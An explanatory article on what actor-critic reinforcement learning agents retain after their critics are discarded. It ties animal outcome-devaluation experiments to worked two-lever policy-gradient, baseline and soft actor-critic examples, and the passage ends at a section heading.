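# Where cached value resides in actor-critic agents deployed without their critics

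## The devaluation test and the two parts of an actor-critic agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning, and also a theory of animal behaviour, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many of its algorithms have an actor-critic design. The actor chooses the agent's actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The critic estimates value, the total future reward to expect from a situation or from an action taken in it, and the learning algorithm uses those estimates to adjust the actor. After training, the critic plays no part in choosing actions, and developers often discard it.

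Suppose an actor-critic agent has learned to press a lever for food pellets. Its developers delete the critic and freeze the policy's weights. The pellets then lose their value, but the agent keeps pressing. What has it stored that makes it continue? Psychologists have asked a similar question about rats since the early 1980s, using a procedure called outcome devaluation, in which they make an outcome less desirable after training and then test whether the animal still acts to get it.

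### The experiment with rats

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) describe a typical devaluation experiment in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. Hungry rats learn to press a lever that drops a pellet into a food magazine, and then to enter the magazine and collect the pellet. After training, the experimenter devalues the pellets without involving the lever, either by feeding the rats pellets until they are full or by pairing the pellets with illness so that the rats come to find them aversive. Finally, the experimenter gives the rats the lever again and counts their presses in extinction, meaning that presses no longer produce food.

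Experimenters withhold food during the test because a rat could learn from it. If a press still produced a pellet, the rat would get the unwanted food straight after pressing and might press less for that reason, so the press count would mix new learning with what the rat had stored beforehand. Any rat also presses less once pressing stops producing food, so experimenters compare rats whose food was devalued with rats whose food was not, using the same unrewarded test. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) describe this control in their book chapter *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*.

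After moderate training, devaluing the food reduces a rat's lever pressing. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed because it is sensitive to the current value of the expected outcome. After long training, this reduction can disappear. In a classic experiment that Adams published in 1982, extensively trained rats pressed just as often for a food that had lost its value. But when rats learn two actions for two different foods, such as pressing a lever for one and pulling a chain for the other, they still favour the action whose food has kept its value, even after extensive training. Magazine entry, the last step before the food, also tends to stay sensitive to devaluation, though Daw and colleagues consider the evidence for this weaker.

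A rat can also keep pressing for a reason unrelated to how it stored the action. *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan, 2001) reviews an experiment in which rats had to perform one action and then another to earn a pellet. Sated rats performed the first action as often as hungry ones and cut back only on the second. Other rats, which had eaten a few of the pellets while sated and away from the levers before the test, cut back on the first action too. The usual interpretation is that a rat that has only eaten pellets when hungry has not learned that they are worth little when it is full. Daw and colleagues think instead that tasting the food makes the rat's planning more certain and so more likely to control its behavior. On either account, an experimenter who doesn't let the rats eat the pellets while sated before the test may mistake planning for habit.

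In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues report that later researchers have had trouble replicating the well-known effect of long training on ratio schedules, where food comes after a number of presses. Insensitivity appears sooner on interval schedules, where food becomes available only after some time has passed and faster pressing earns little extra. They also point out that the test identifies a habit by the lack of a difference between devalued and control rats. A small sample can produce the same result, as can rats that are confused or trying out other options, or a long test in which both groups end up barely pressing. Even when a rat really does persist, the test shows only that its pressing is not under goal-directed control, and does not identify what drives it instead.

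### Cached values

Daw and colleagues proposed that the persistent rat acts on cached values. They define caching as attaching to an action or situation "a scalar summary of its long-run future value". This summary is a single number, with no record of which outcome produced it.

Two drawings of the lever task illustrate the idea. One is a tree of possible events. From the starting state, pressing the lever leads to a state with food in the magazine, while entering the magazine straight away leads to nothing. Once the food is there, entering the magazine obtains it, for a reward of 1, and pressing again forfeits it, for a reward of 0. An agent that has learned this tree can work out the value of a press by following the branches to the food. The other drawing shows the cache, which holds only a number for each action in each state. At the start, pressing has a value of 1 and entering the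 magazine a value of 0; when food is waiting, these values are reversed. The cache does not record that the value of pressing comes from a food pellet.

If the pellet's value then drops to 0, the agent with the tree searches again and computes a value of 0 for both actions, but the cached value stays at 1. Daw and colleagues turn values into choices with a softmax, a function that makes the probability of each action proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours the better action. For example, if $\beta$ is 3, values of 1 and 0 give the lever a probability of about 95 per cent. After the devaluation, the agent with the cached value still chooses the lever with that probability, while the agent with the tree chooses it with a probability of 50 per cent.

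The cached value of pressing persists even if the rat has already learned that the pellet is bad. Caching methods learn by bootstrapping, which means they use the value already stored for the next state in place of rewards not yet observed. A change in the pellet's worth therefore spreads backwards one step at a time, and only along paths the rat takes. The value of pressing stays high until the rat has pressed, collected a pellet and found it bad, usually several times. An extinction test prevents the rat from learning this way because no pellet arrives.

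This explains why a caching rat would persist, but not when rats cache. Daw and colleagues simulated an agent with both systems, in which the system with the more certain estimate of an action's value controlled that action. The tree's estimates improve more with each experience, so they are more certain early in training. But searching the tree adds some error at every step that practice does not remove, while reading a cached value adds none. With enough training, the cache's estimate became more certain for the lever press, which is two steps from the food. Magazine entry, only one step away, stayed under the tree's control. So did both actions in the task with two foods, where the same amount of experience had to cover more states. The simulation reproduced the general pattern of the rats' sensitivity to devaluation, though Daw and colleagues did not try to fit the exact response rates.

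Brain lesions support the division into two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive. The lesions do not show what the system that takes over after long training stores. Stored values would explain why rats keep responding after devaluation, but so would anything else stored without a link to the outcome.

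### Repetition without value

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, built a model on the second possibility. In it a habit grows because the animal has performed the action, whatever followed. Each time the animal acts in a given situation, the habit strength of the action it took moves a little towards 1 and the strengths of the other available actions move a little towards 0. For an action $a$ with habit strength $H(a)$, this comes to

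$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) + \alpha\,[\,d(a) - H(a)\,],$$

where $d(a)$ is 1 if the animal took action $a$ and 0 if it did not, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Pauli et al., in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, use the same indicator for the part of habit learning that depends on repetition. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the lever starts at 0, ten presses in a row bring its strength to 0.65 and fifty bring it to 0.99. The formula has no term for reward. A pellet, an empty magazine or an electric shock after each press would leave those figures as they are.

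In this model, a goal-directed system that does use values first gets the rat to press the lever. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, a later chapter on the same model by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, describes how behaviour then passes from one system to the other. The repetition rule counts every past action, including those that the goal-directed system chose. If that system keeps choosing the lever because the pellets are good, the lever gains habit strength, which remains when the pellets are no longer good. Reward thus affects the habit only through what the animal does.

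One of their simulations shows the resulting lag. For 1,000 trials, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is; then the reward probabilities swap. The goal-directed values change over soon after the swap. The habit strengths keep favouring A and shift towards B only after the agent has been choosing B consistently for some time. On each trial, the agent acts on a weighted mixture of the two systems. The weight on the goal-directed system shrinks as habits build up, and grows again after the swap, when following the habit no longer brings reward.

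The idea is older than reinforcement learning. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) traces it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, whose law of effect held that animals repeat actions that lead to reward. Thorndike also proposed a less famous law of exercise, which held that merely repeating an action makes it more likely. Miller and colleagues add an argument based on brain studies. Damage to particular circuits can separate habits from goal-directed actions fairly cleanly, yet studies that look for cached values and tree-like planning tend to find both in the same regions, mostly those linked to goal-directed control. They conclude that cached values are part of goal-directed control and that habits are something else. That grouping is hard to reconcile with the devaluation test, which an agent running on cached values alone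 would fail.

Watson and colleagues' review found little direct evidence that repetition builds habits, and noted that extra training often fails to strengthen habits in people, which is a problem for a theory based on repetition. The model can explain those failures only through the mechanism that shifts weight between its two systems. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) have since varied how often people made a response separately from how much it earned, and in one task they gave no reward. People who had made a choice more often in training later showed a stronger habit for it. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) also reports, from fitting computational models to people's choices, that habits grow with the number of repetitions. So repetition can probably build a habit without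 reward. It is harder to tell whether repetition built the habit in Adams's rats, because in ordinary lever training the animal that presses most also collects the most pellets.

### The actor, the critic and the policy gradient

An artificial agent has the advantage that its learning rule is known. Write $\pi(a|s)$ for the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation, or state, $s$. The state value $V(s)$ is the total future reward to expect from $s$ onwards if the agent follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total to expect if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows its policy after that. (Most algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay; the example below leaves this out.) The difference between the two is the advantage,

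$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

In the lever task, an agent in the starting state presses the lever 80 per cent of the time and otherwise enters the empty magazine. It always collects the food once it has dropped. Pressing has an action value of 1 and entering the magazine has 0, so the state value is 0.8. The advantage of pressing is therefore 0.2 and that of entering is −0.8. If the agent comes to press every time, the state value rises to 1 and the advantage of pressing falls to 0, although its action value is still 1. Dayan suggested this fall as a model of how a chosen action becomes a habit.

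A critic that has learned the state values can supply these advantages one step at a time, through a quantity called the prediction error:

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s).$$

Here $r$ is the reward that has just arrived and $s'$ is the new state. A lever press brings no reward by itself, but it leads from a state worth 0.8 to a state worth 1, so $\delta$ is 0.2. Going straight to the magazine gives a $\delta$ of −0.8. An actor-critic algorithm uses $\delta$ to correct the critic's estimate of $V(s)$ and to make the action just taken more probable if $\delta$ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

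The mathematical basis for adjusting the actor in this way is the policy-gradient theorem. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's weights and $J(\theta)$ for the total reward to expect from a policy with those weights. In the form in which Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, present it, the theorem is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big].$$

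The left side is the direction of weight change that increases expected reward fastest. On the right, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the weight change that makes action $a$ more probable in state $s$, and the action value sets the size of that change. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states and actions the agent encounters while following its policy. Subtracting $V(s)$ from $Q(s,a)$ leaves this average unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy. A value estimate subtracted for this purpose is called a baseline, and with it the advantage replaces the action value in the formula.

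An algorithm can follow this gradient without a critic. The oldest and simplest method, REINFORCE, sums the reward the agent collects after an action and uses that sum, the return, as its estimate of $Q(s,a)$. Because no table or network of values persists, some psychologists have recommended policy-gradient methods for modelling behaviour without assuming that the brain represents value. Fox and Loewenstein object that these methods still need value in order to learn. The return is itself an estimate of value, even if the algorithm then discards it, and the immediate reward cannot replace it except in the simplest tasks, where one choice leads directly to one payoff. In the lever task, for example, a press earns nothing immediately, so a rule that strengthened actions by their immediate reward would never strengthen the press. Policy-gradient learning therefore differs from the habit rule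 of Miller and colleagues, in which neither reward nor value affects the update.

All these formulas use value to change the policy. When the trained agent acts, it feeds the current state into the actor, gets a probability for each action and samples one, without using $V$ or $Q$. Developers can therefore delete the critic, and with the weights frozen, the agent is exactly as likely to press the lever as before. An agent that chooses by comparing stored action values, like the caching system in the simulations of Daw and colleagues, would have no basis for choosing without them, because its policy is calculated entirely from those values.

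In their book chapter, Daw and colleagues consider a caching system with a separate actor, in which the critic's cached values can be used to learn a "cached policy" that indicates the best action in each state. They add in a footnote that only the policy ultimately determines the decisions. An agent without its critic may hold only this policy, in the form of action preferences that a softmax turns into probabilities. Value estimates shaped these preferences during training, but the preferences are not themselves estimates of reward. The agent would keep pressing for a worthless pellet, as would an agent with cached values or one with a habit of pure repetition.

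## What a policy-gradient agent's preferences store: a two-lever example

A task with two levers is small enough to work out by hand, and it shows how an actor's preferences come apart from the values that trained them. Lever A gives a food worth 1 and lever B gives a different food worth 0.6. The food arrives as soon as the agent presses, and then the agent chooses again, so the task has only one state. The critic holds a single number, $V$, which estimates the reward to expect from a press. The actor holds two, the action preferences $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and a softmax turns them into probabilities:

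$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}.$$

All three numbers start at 0, so the agent begins by pressing each lever half the time. After each press it makes these updates, with a learning rate of 0.2 for both the critic and the actor:

$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V \leftarrow V + 0.2\,\delta, \qquad \theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + 0.2\,\delta\,[\,d(a) - \pi(a)\,].$$

The prediction error $\delta$ has no next-state term because nothing follows the food. As in the habit rule, $d(a)$ is 1 for the lever the agent pressed and 0 for the other. $\pi(a)$ is the lever's probability at the time of the press. The bracket is the gradient of the chosen lever's log-probability, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$, for a softmax. If $\delta$ is positive, the preference for the chosen lever rises by $0.2\,\delta\,(1-\pi)$ and the other preference falls by $0.2\,\delta$ times the other lever's probability.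 If $\delta$ is negative, both changes reverse. With two levers the changes are equal in size, so the preferences always add up to 0.

Suppose the agent presses A first. The food is worth 1 and $V$ is 0, so $\delta$ is 1. $V$ rises to 0.2, the preferences become +0.1 and −0.1, and $P(A)$ rises to about 0.55. The preference for B has fallen although the agent has never tried B. An agent that stored an action value for each lever would not have changed its estimate for B.

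Next the agent presses B. The food is worth 0.6 and $V$ is 0.2, so $\delta$ is 0.4. $V$ rises to 0.28. The preference for B rises by 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.55, or 0.044, and the preference for A falls by the same amount. The preferences are now +0.056 for A and −0.056 for B, and $P(A)$ drops to about 0.53. The agent's preference for the worse lever rose because the food was better than the critic's estimate, which was still far too low. Once $V$ is above 0.6, pressing B gives a negative $\delta$ and lowers the preference for B. If the agent presses the two levers about equally often, $V$ passes 0.6 after roughly seven presses.

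### What the preferences keep and what they lose

If the agent had pressed B first and then A, it would have received the same two foods but ended with different preferences. Pressing B would have lowered $P(A)$ to 0.470, and pressing A, with a $\delta$ of 0.88, would then have raised it to 0.517. In the original order it ended at 0.528. An agent that kept a separate action value for each lever, and moved it a fifth of the way towards each reward, would hold 0.2 for A and 0.12 for B in either order. The order matters for the actor because each update depends on $V$ and the current probabilities, and earlier presses affect both.

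With longer training, the preferences also separate from the values in size. Write $p$ for $P(A)$. A press of A happens with probability $p$ and changes the gap $\theta_A - \theta_B$ by $0.4(1-V)(1-p)$. A press of B happens with probability $1-p$ and changes the gap by $-0.4(0.6-V)p$. The average change is therefore

$$0.4\,p(1-p)\,[(1-V) - (0.6-V)] = 0.16\,p(1-p).$$

This is positive for any $p$ between 0 and 1, so on average the gap widens with every press, but more slowly as the agent becomes more likely to press A. If each press changed the gap by exactly the average amount, the gap would grow as follows.

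| Presses | Preference gap | $P(A)$ | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 0.9994 | 0.4 |

The preference gap happens to match the difference in value after about ten presses, but it then keeps growing, whereas stored action values would approach 1 and 0.6 and stay there.

The trained agent's preferences are not enough to work out how much better A's food is. If B's food were worth 0.9, the difference in value would be 0.1 and the average change would be a quarter as large. The agent would reach a gap of 2.4 after 400 presses instead of 100, and at that point it would press A just as often as the first agent did. The preferences also don't store the overall level of reward, because the average change depends only on the difference in value between the foods. Foods worth 10 and 9.6 would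 produce the same average change, as would two unpleasant outcomes worth −0.6 and −1.

The zero point of the preferences is also arbitrary. Adding 100 to both preferences multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{100}$, which cancels. A preference of 0 therefore doesn't mean that a lever is worthless, as an action value of 0 would.

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, give an example in which an actor's weights don't preserve even the ranking of the actions. Four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor may learn always to choose the third, or always to choose the fourth, since either policy is optimal. If it settles on the third, its final weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. Nobody could tell from these weights that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. Hayden and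 Niv conclude that one cannot read an actor's tendencies as action values.

### Why the critic's estimate cancels on average

$V$ dropped out of the average change above, so the critic's estimate could have been anything. The same holds for every policy-gradient agent whose baseline depends on the state but not on the action. Let $b(s)$ be the baseline. Its average contribution to the gradient in state $s$ is

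$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The first step uses $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so the probability cancels. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. The baseline can come out in front of the sum only because it is the same for every action.

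The critic's value estimate for the state in which the agent chooses can be badly wrong and still leave the actor's average direction correct. At the start of training, the two levers are equally likely to be pressed. If $V$ is 0, pressing A widens the preference gap by 0.2 and pressing B narrows it by 0.12, for an average change of +0.04. If $V$ has the correct value of 0.8, pressing either lever widens the gap by 0.04. If $V$ is 5, pressing A narrows the gap by 0.8 and pressing B widens it by 0.88, so the average is still +0.04.

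### How a bootstrapped critic passes its errors to the actor

The cancellation fails when the critic's error differs between actions. Suppose each lever, instead of delivering food directly, leads to a state where its food is waiting in a magazine and the agent needs another step to collect it. A press now earns nothing, so its prediction error is $V(s') - V(s)$, the estimate for the new state minus the estimate for the old one. An error in $V(s)$ still cancels because it affects both levers equally, but an error in $V(s')$ does not, because each lever leads to a different state.

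Suppose the critic correctly values the state with food A at 1 but overestimates the state with food B at 1.2, and $V(s)$ is 0.8. Starting from equal preferences, pressing A gives a $\delta$ of 0.2 and raises the preference for A relative to B by 0.04. Pressing B gives a $\delta$ of +0.4 instead of the correct −0.2, which lowers the relative preference for A by 0.08. The average change is now −0.02 instead of +0.04, so the actor is learning to prefer the worse lever.

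The critic's estimate for food B soon improves. Each time the agent collects food B, the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards 0.6, from 1.2 to 1.08 and then to 0.984, which is below the estimate for food A. But the preferences changed by the error stay that way until further presses, with more accurate prediction errors, change them back. If training stops before then, the frozen actor keeps the effect of a mistake that the critic no longer makes. In a large network the mistake can last much longer, since the critic uses the same weights for many states and correcting the estimate for one may make the estimate for another less accurate.

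An agent can avoid this bias by waiting for the food and using the actual return, as REINFORCE does, at the price of noisier updates. Kakade, in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, uses another remedy, which restricts the form of the critic. A "compatible" critic estimates action values as $f(s,a) = w \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$, with one weight in $w$ for each weight of the policy. If $w$ minimises the average squared error between $f$ and the true action values, then

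$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - Q)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = 0,$$

because this is the condition for the minimum. Replacing $Q$ with $f$ in the policy gradient therefore changes nothing. For the two levers at equal odds, the best compatible critic gives 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. As estimates of 1 and 0.6 these are poor, but their difference is right, and the actor's average update depends only on the difference. The guarantee covers a critic fitted to the true action values. A critic that bootstraps fits its estimates partly to other estimates of its own, so it can still pass on an error in $V(s')$.

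### Preferences as accumulated advantages

Compatible critics also give a more exact account of what the preferences contain. The ordinary gradient treats a change of 1 in a preference as equally large whatever the agent's current preferences. But raising the preference for A by 1 hardly changes the behaviour of an agent that already presses A 99.9 per cent of the time, while it clearly changes the behaviour of one that presses A 50 per cent of the time. The natural gradient instead measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. Kakade proved that the natural gradient equals $w$, the weights of the best compatible critic.

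For a softmax with a separate preference for each action in each state, this gives a very simple update. Each step adds a multiple $\eta$ of the action's current advantage to its preference, so after $T$ steps

$$\theta_T(s,a) = \theta_0(s,a) + \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_t(s,a),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage under the policy that the agent had at step $t$. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) writes the same method as an update to the probabilities, which it multiplies by $e^{\eta Q}$ and rescales so that they add up to 1. Using $Q$ in place of the advantage gives the same policy, because the two differ by $V(s)$, and the softmax removes anything that is the same for every action.

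The preferences themselves differ, however. With the original two levers, $\eta$ = 0.2 and exact advantages, the advantage of A is always 0.4 more than that of B, so the gap between their preferences widens by 0.08 at every step and reaches 8 after 100 steps. The advantage of A falls towards 0 as the agent comes to choose A nearly every time, so the preference for A levels off at about 0.7, while the preference for B sinks to about −7.3. An actor that added up action values instead would have preferences of 20 and 12. Both actors press A with a probability of 0.9997, so an observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour.

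Dividing the second actor's preferences by $\eta T$, which is 20, gives 1 and 0.6, the exact values of the two foods. So Hayden and Niv's conclusion does not hold for every actor. Someone who knew the update rule, the step size and the number of steps could recover both values from the second actor, but only their difference, 0.4, from the first.

That recovery depends on the foods' values staying constant throughout training. If the foods swapped values after 50 of the 100 steps, the gap would grow by 4 in the first half of training and close in the second. The agent would end up indifferent between the levers, even though B's food had been better for the last 50 steps. Stored action values that moved a fifth of the way towards each new reward would have almost fully adjusted to the swap by then.

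In a task with several steps, this mixing of old and new happens even if the rewards never change. The value of an early action depends on what the agent does afterwards, and the agent does better as it learns. The preferences therefore add up the advantages of successive policies, including the poor early ones, and need not match the advantages of the final policy. The step size $\eta$ affects how much influence earlier updates keep. As $\eta$ grows without limit, a natural-gradient update approaches choosing the action with the highest current estimate, and earlier updates no longer affect the choice.

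The agent with the hand-worked updates follows the ordinary gradient, which on average adds an action's advantage times its probability to that action's preference. When there are several states, the gradient also multiplies this by how often the agent visits each one, so the agent's preferences depend partly on frequency. Kakade showed how large this effect can be with a two-state example in which staying put earned 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. The simulated agent initially spent 80 per cent of its time in the first state. The ordinary gradient strengthened staying there faster, which made visits to the second state rarer and slowed learning about it further, until the agent spent only about one ten-millionth of its time in the second state. The ordinary gradient eventually reached the better policy, but the natural gradient reached it about ten million times sooner.

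Under either gradient, the preference gap between the two levers has no upper limit. Soft actor-critic, a later algorithm, fits a policy whose log-probabilities equal scaled advantages, which gives the gap a finite target.

### How baselines change what a single agent learns

The proof shows that a baseline cancels on average over the actions the agent might take. In practice the agent takes one action, updates, and then chooses its next action with the updated policy. A chance press can therefore affect which lever the agent presses next, and so what it learns.

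A baseline $b$ contributes $-b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ to each update. If $b$ is −1 and the learning rate is $\alpha$, this adds $\alpha\,[\,d(a) - \pi(a)\,]$ to each preference. The habit rule of Miller and colleagues adds $\alpha\,[\,d(a) - H(a)\,]$ to each habit strength, so the only difference is that it subtracts the action's habit strength instead of its probability. A baseline that is too low thus strengthens an action because the agent took it, whatever reward followed. The baseline's contribution averages to zero over the actions the agent might have taken, but it need not cancel out in a particular run.

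Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied the effect in simple choice tasks. In one task, an agent learning by the natural gradient chose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, with a baseline of −1. The worthless action's reward was 1 above the baseline, so choosing that action reinforced it. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs ended on the worthless action, from the smallest step size to the largest. They also prove that such an agent has a positive probability of choosing the worthless action forever. They call this tendency to lock onto actions already taken "committal" behaviour.

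Researchers usually subtract a baseline to reduce the variance of the updates, so Chung and colleagues tested whether variance could explain the failures. Their agent had three actions, worth 1, 0.7 and 0. At first it chose the worst about 88 per cent of the time and the best less than 1 per cent. They calculated the baseline with the lowest variance and then moved it up or down by 0.5, which raises the variance by the same amount either way. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the action worth 0.7, as did some runs with the lowest-variance baseline. Every run found the best action when the agent used the higher baseline or the policy's true value as the baseline.

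A baseline between the best and second-best rewards works well because every update favours the best action. The best action gains probability when the agent takes it, because its reward is above the baseline, while any other action loses probability when taken because its reward is below. For the two levers, any $V$ between 0.6 and 1 has this effect.

The same pattern appeared in a task with many steps, a ten-by-ten grid of four rooms. The two rooms next to the starting room had goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room had a goal worth 1. When Chung and colleagues set the baseline to 1 less than the minimum-variance baseline, the agent settled on a policy that reached none of the goals in the time allowed. Agents with higher baselines kept trying different actions for longer and earned more, though they did not fully reach the best policy.

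*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, in the one-state case, an agent that samples its actions and follows the natural gradient reaches the best policy with probability 1 if it uses the true state value as its baseline and a suitably controlled step size. Without a baseline, the agent can settle permanently on a worse action. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, so that the probability of the best action never shrinks to zero. Lower variance cannot explain the benefit, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline.

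A learned critic only approximates that baseline, and the one in the two-lever agent starts at 0, below the worth of both foods. Suppose that by bad luck the agent begins with twenty presses of B. If $V$ stayed at 0, these would lower $P(A)$ to about 18 per cent. When $V$ learns as usual, it rises towards 0.6, so each further press of B gives a smaller $\delta$, and $P(A)$ levels off at about 37 per cent. The critic reduces the shift towards B, but an actor frozen at that point would still favour B, the worse lever, even though a reward followed every press, the critic's estimate for the recent presses was nearly right, and neither food's worth had changed.

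### The dispute over "value-free" learning

Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether agents of this kind should count as using value. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, say that policy-gradient models learn a policy "without the intermediate step of value-learning". They recommend these models over ones that compare stored action values, as a simpler account of how people and animals learn from the consequences of their actions.

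The two-lever agent has an intermediate step of this kind because its critic learns $V$, but the critic is optional. *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* models a two-choice task with a REINFORCE rule that multiplies the reward by the stimulus strength and by 1 minus the probability of the choice made. A rule like this for the two levers would use the reward in place of $\delta$ and keep no value estimate between presses.

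Fox and Loewenstein count the return in REINFORCE as an estimate of value, but they call it "volatile" because the agent does not keep it for the next episode. They point out that in agents that store action values, the policy is volatile instead, because these agents derive it from the values at each choice rather than storing it separately. In these terms, an actor-critic agent in training keeps both a policy and values, while a frozen actor without its critic does not compute even a volatile value. Fox and Loewenstein also warn that tasks like the two levers make policy-gradient learning look more independent of value than it is, because reward and value coincide when every choice leads straight to its payoff.

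*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) also holds that policy-gradient and actor-critic agents use value to learn but not to choose. Sripada adds that the learned policy still carries information about value, since an optimal policy selects the actions that maximise expected reward.

This last argument assumes that training has found an optimal policy. The agents that Chung and colleagues left stuck on the action worth 0.7 also had strong preferences, which would be indistinguishable from those of an agent that had found the best action. Even an optimal policy shows only which action is better, not by how much, as with the agents that reached the same preference gap after 100 and 400 presses.

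Much of this dispute is about words. Hayden and Niv define value as the worth of a single item on a scale common to all items, and explicitly not as the expected sum of future rewards. By that definition, they can treat an actor as choosing without value even while its critic learns state values. Fox and Loewenstein mean the expected sum, and they count it wherever an algorithm computes it, even briefly. Both sides could write down the same updates for the two-lever agent and would predict the same presses. Whether to call the agent value-free depends on whether the term refers only to how it chooses or also to how it learned.

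Other differences concern mechanism, and experiments could in principle detect them. One is whether the learner keeps a value estimate between episodes. A learner with a lasting critic can update after every step, but basic REINFORCE must remember the whole sequence of states and actions until the return is known. Fox and Loewenstein argue that a fair comparison of the two as models of the brain should count this memory as part of each model's complexity. Another difference is the effect of a choice on the unchosen option. The first press of A lowered the preference for B, whereas an agent that stored action values would have kept its estimate of B unchanged.

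Cached policies can also differ in mechanism. Daw and colleagues distinguish a cached policy from cached values in their chapter, but the actor they then model stores advantages. Once the agent nearly always presses A, the state value is close to 1 and the stored advantages are close to 0 for A and −0.4 for B. Adding the state value to each gives back the action values, 1 and 0.6. Deleting the critic would remove the state value, but the actor would still store the difference in value between the foods, in units of reward.

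An actor like this has a cached policy, because it can choose by comparing its stored advantages, but it also has a table of relative values. The hand-worked agent's preferences are a cached policy but not a table of relative values. Both actors would keep favouring lever A if food A lost its worth after training, but extra training beforehand would affect them differently. If the actor with stored advantages chooses using a softmax with $\beta = 3$, it presses A about 77 per cent of the time once it has learned the advantages, and further practice doesn't change this. The hand-worked agent presses A 92 per cent of the time after 100 presses and 99.3 per cent after 1,000. An actor with stored advantages could show the same rise only if $\beta$ also increased with practice, so an experimenter would have to examine the stored numbers as well as the choices to tell the two apart with certainty.

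## Soft actor-critic: a policy fitted to action values

The two-lever agent's preference gap keeps growing because its updates give the preferences no target. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced an algorithm that gives them one. Its agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\,\big], \qquad H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s).$$

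$H$ is the entropy of the policy in a state. With two levers, it is 0 if the agent always presses the same one and 0.69 if it presses each half the time. From here on, $\alpha$ stands for the temperature instead of a learning rate. The temperature sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth.

The bonus changes what the critic estimates. A "soft" action value $Q(s,a)$ is the reward to expect after taking action $a$, plus the entropy bonuses from all later states. The soft state value also includes the bonus for the current state:

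$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\big[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s)\,\big].$$

### How the critic trains the actor

The agent stores each step (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer. To train the critic, the algorithm draws old steps from the buffer and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$. Haarnoja and colleagues use two critics and take the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. To train the actor, the algorithm draws states from the buffer and shifts the actor's probabilities towards a softmax of the critic's values, $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$ rescaled to add up to 1. It measures the mismatch between these two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

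Rewards affect the actor only through the critic. The actor's update has no reward term, unlike the prediction error that trained the two-lever agent, and the actor can learn about an action the agent did not take on that occasion.

Reducing the divergence in a state amounts to increasing $\sum_a \pi(a|s)[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s)]$. For the two levers, let $g$ be the preference gap and $p$ the probability of pressing A, and treat each press as a separate episode, so that the action values are just the foods' worth. With the same learning rate as before, the average change in the gap is

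$$0.4\,p(1-p)\,[\,0.4 - \alpha g\,].$$

Without the term $-\alpha g$, this is the update that widened the gap forever. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the change shrinks to zero when $g$ reaches 2, so the gap settles there, getting to 1.9 after about 250 presses. It would settle at 2 from any starting point, so a converged actor contains no information about the order in which the agent tried the levers. If the foods swapped values and training went on for long enough, the gap would move to −2, however long the agent had trained beforehand.

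### Log-probabilities as scaled advantages

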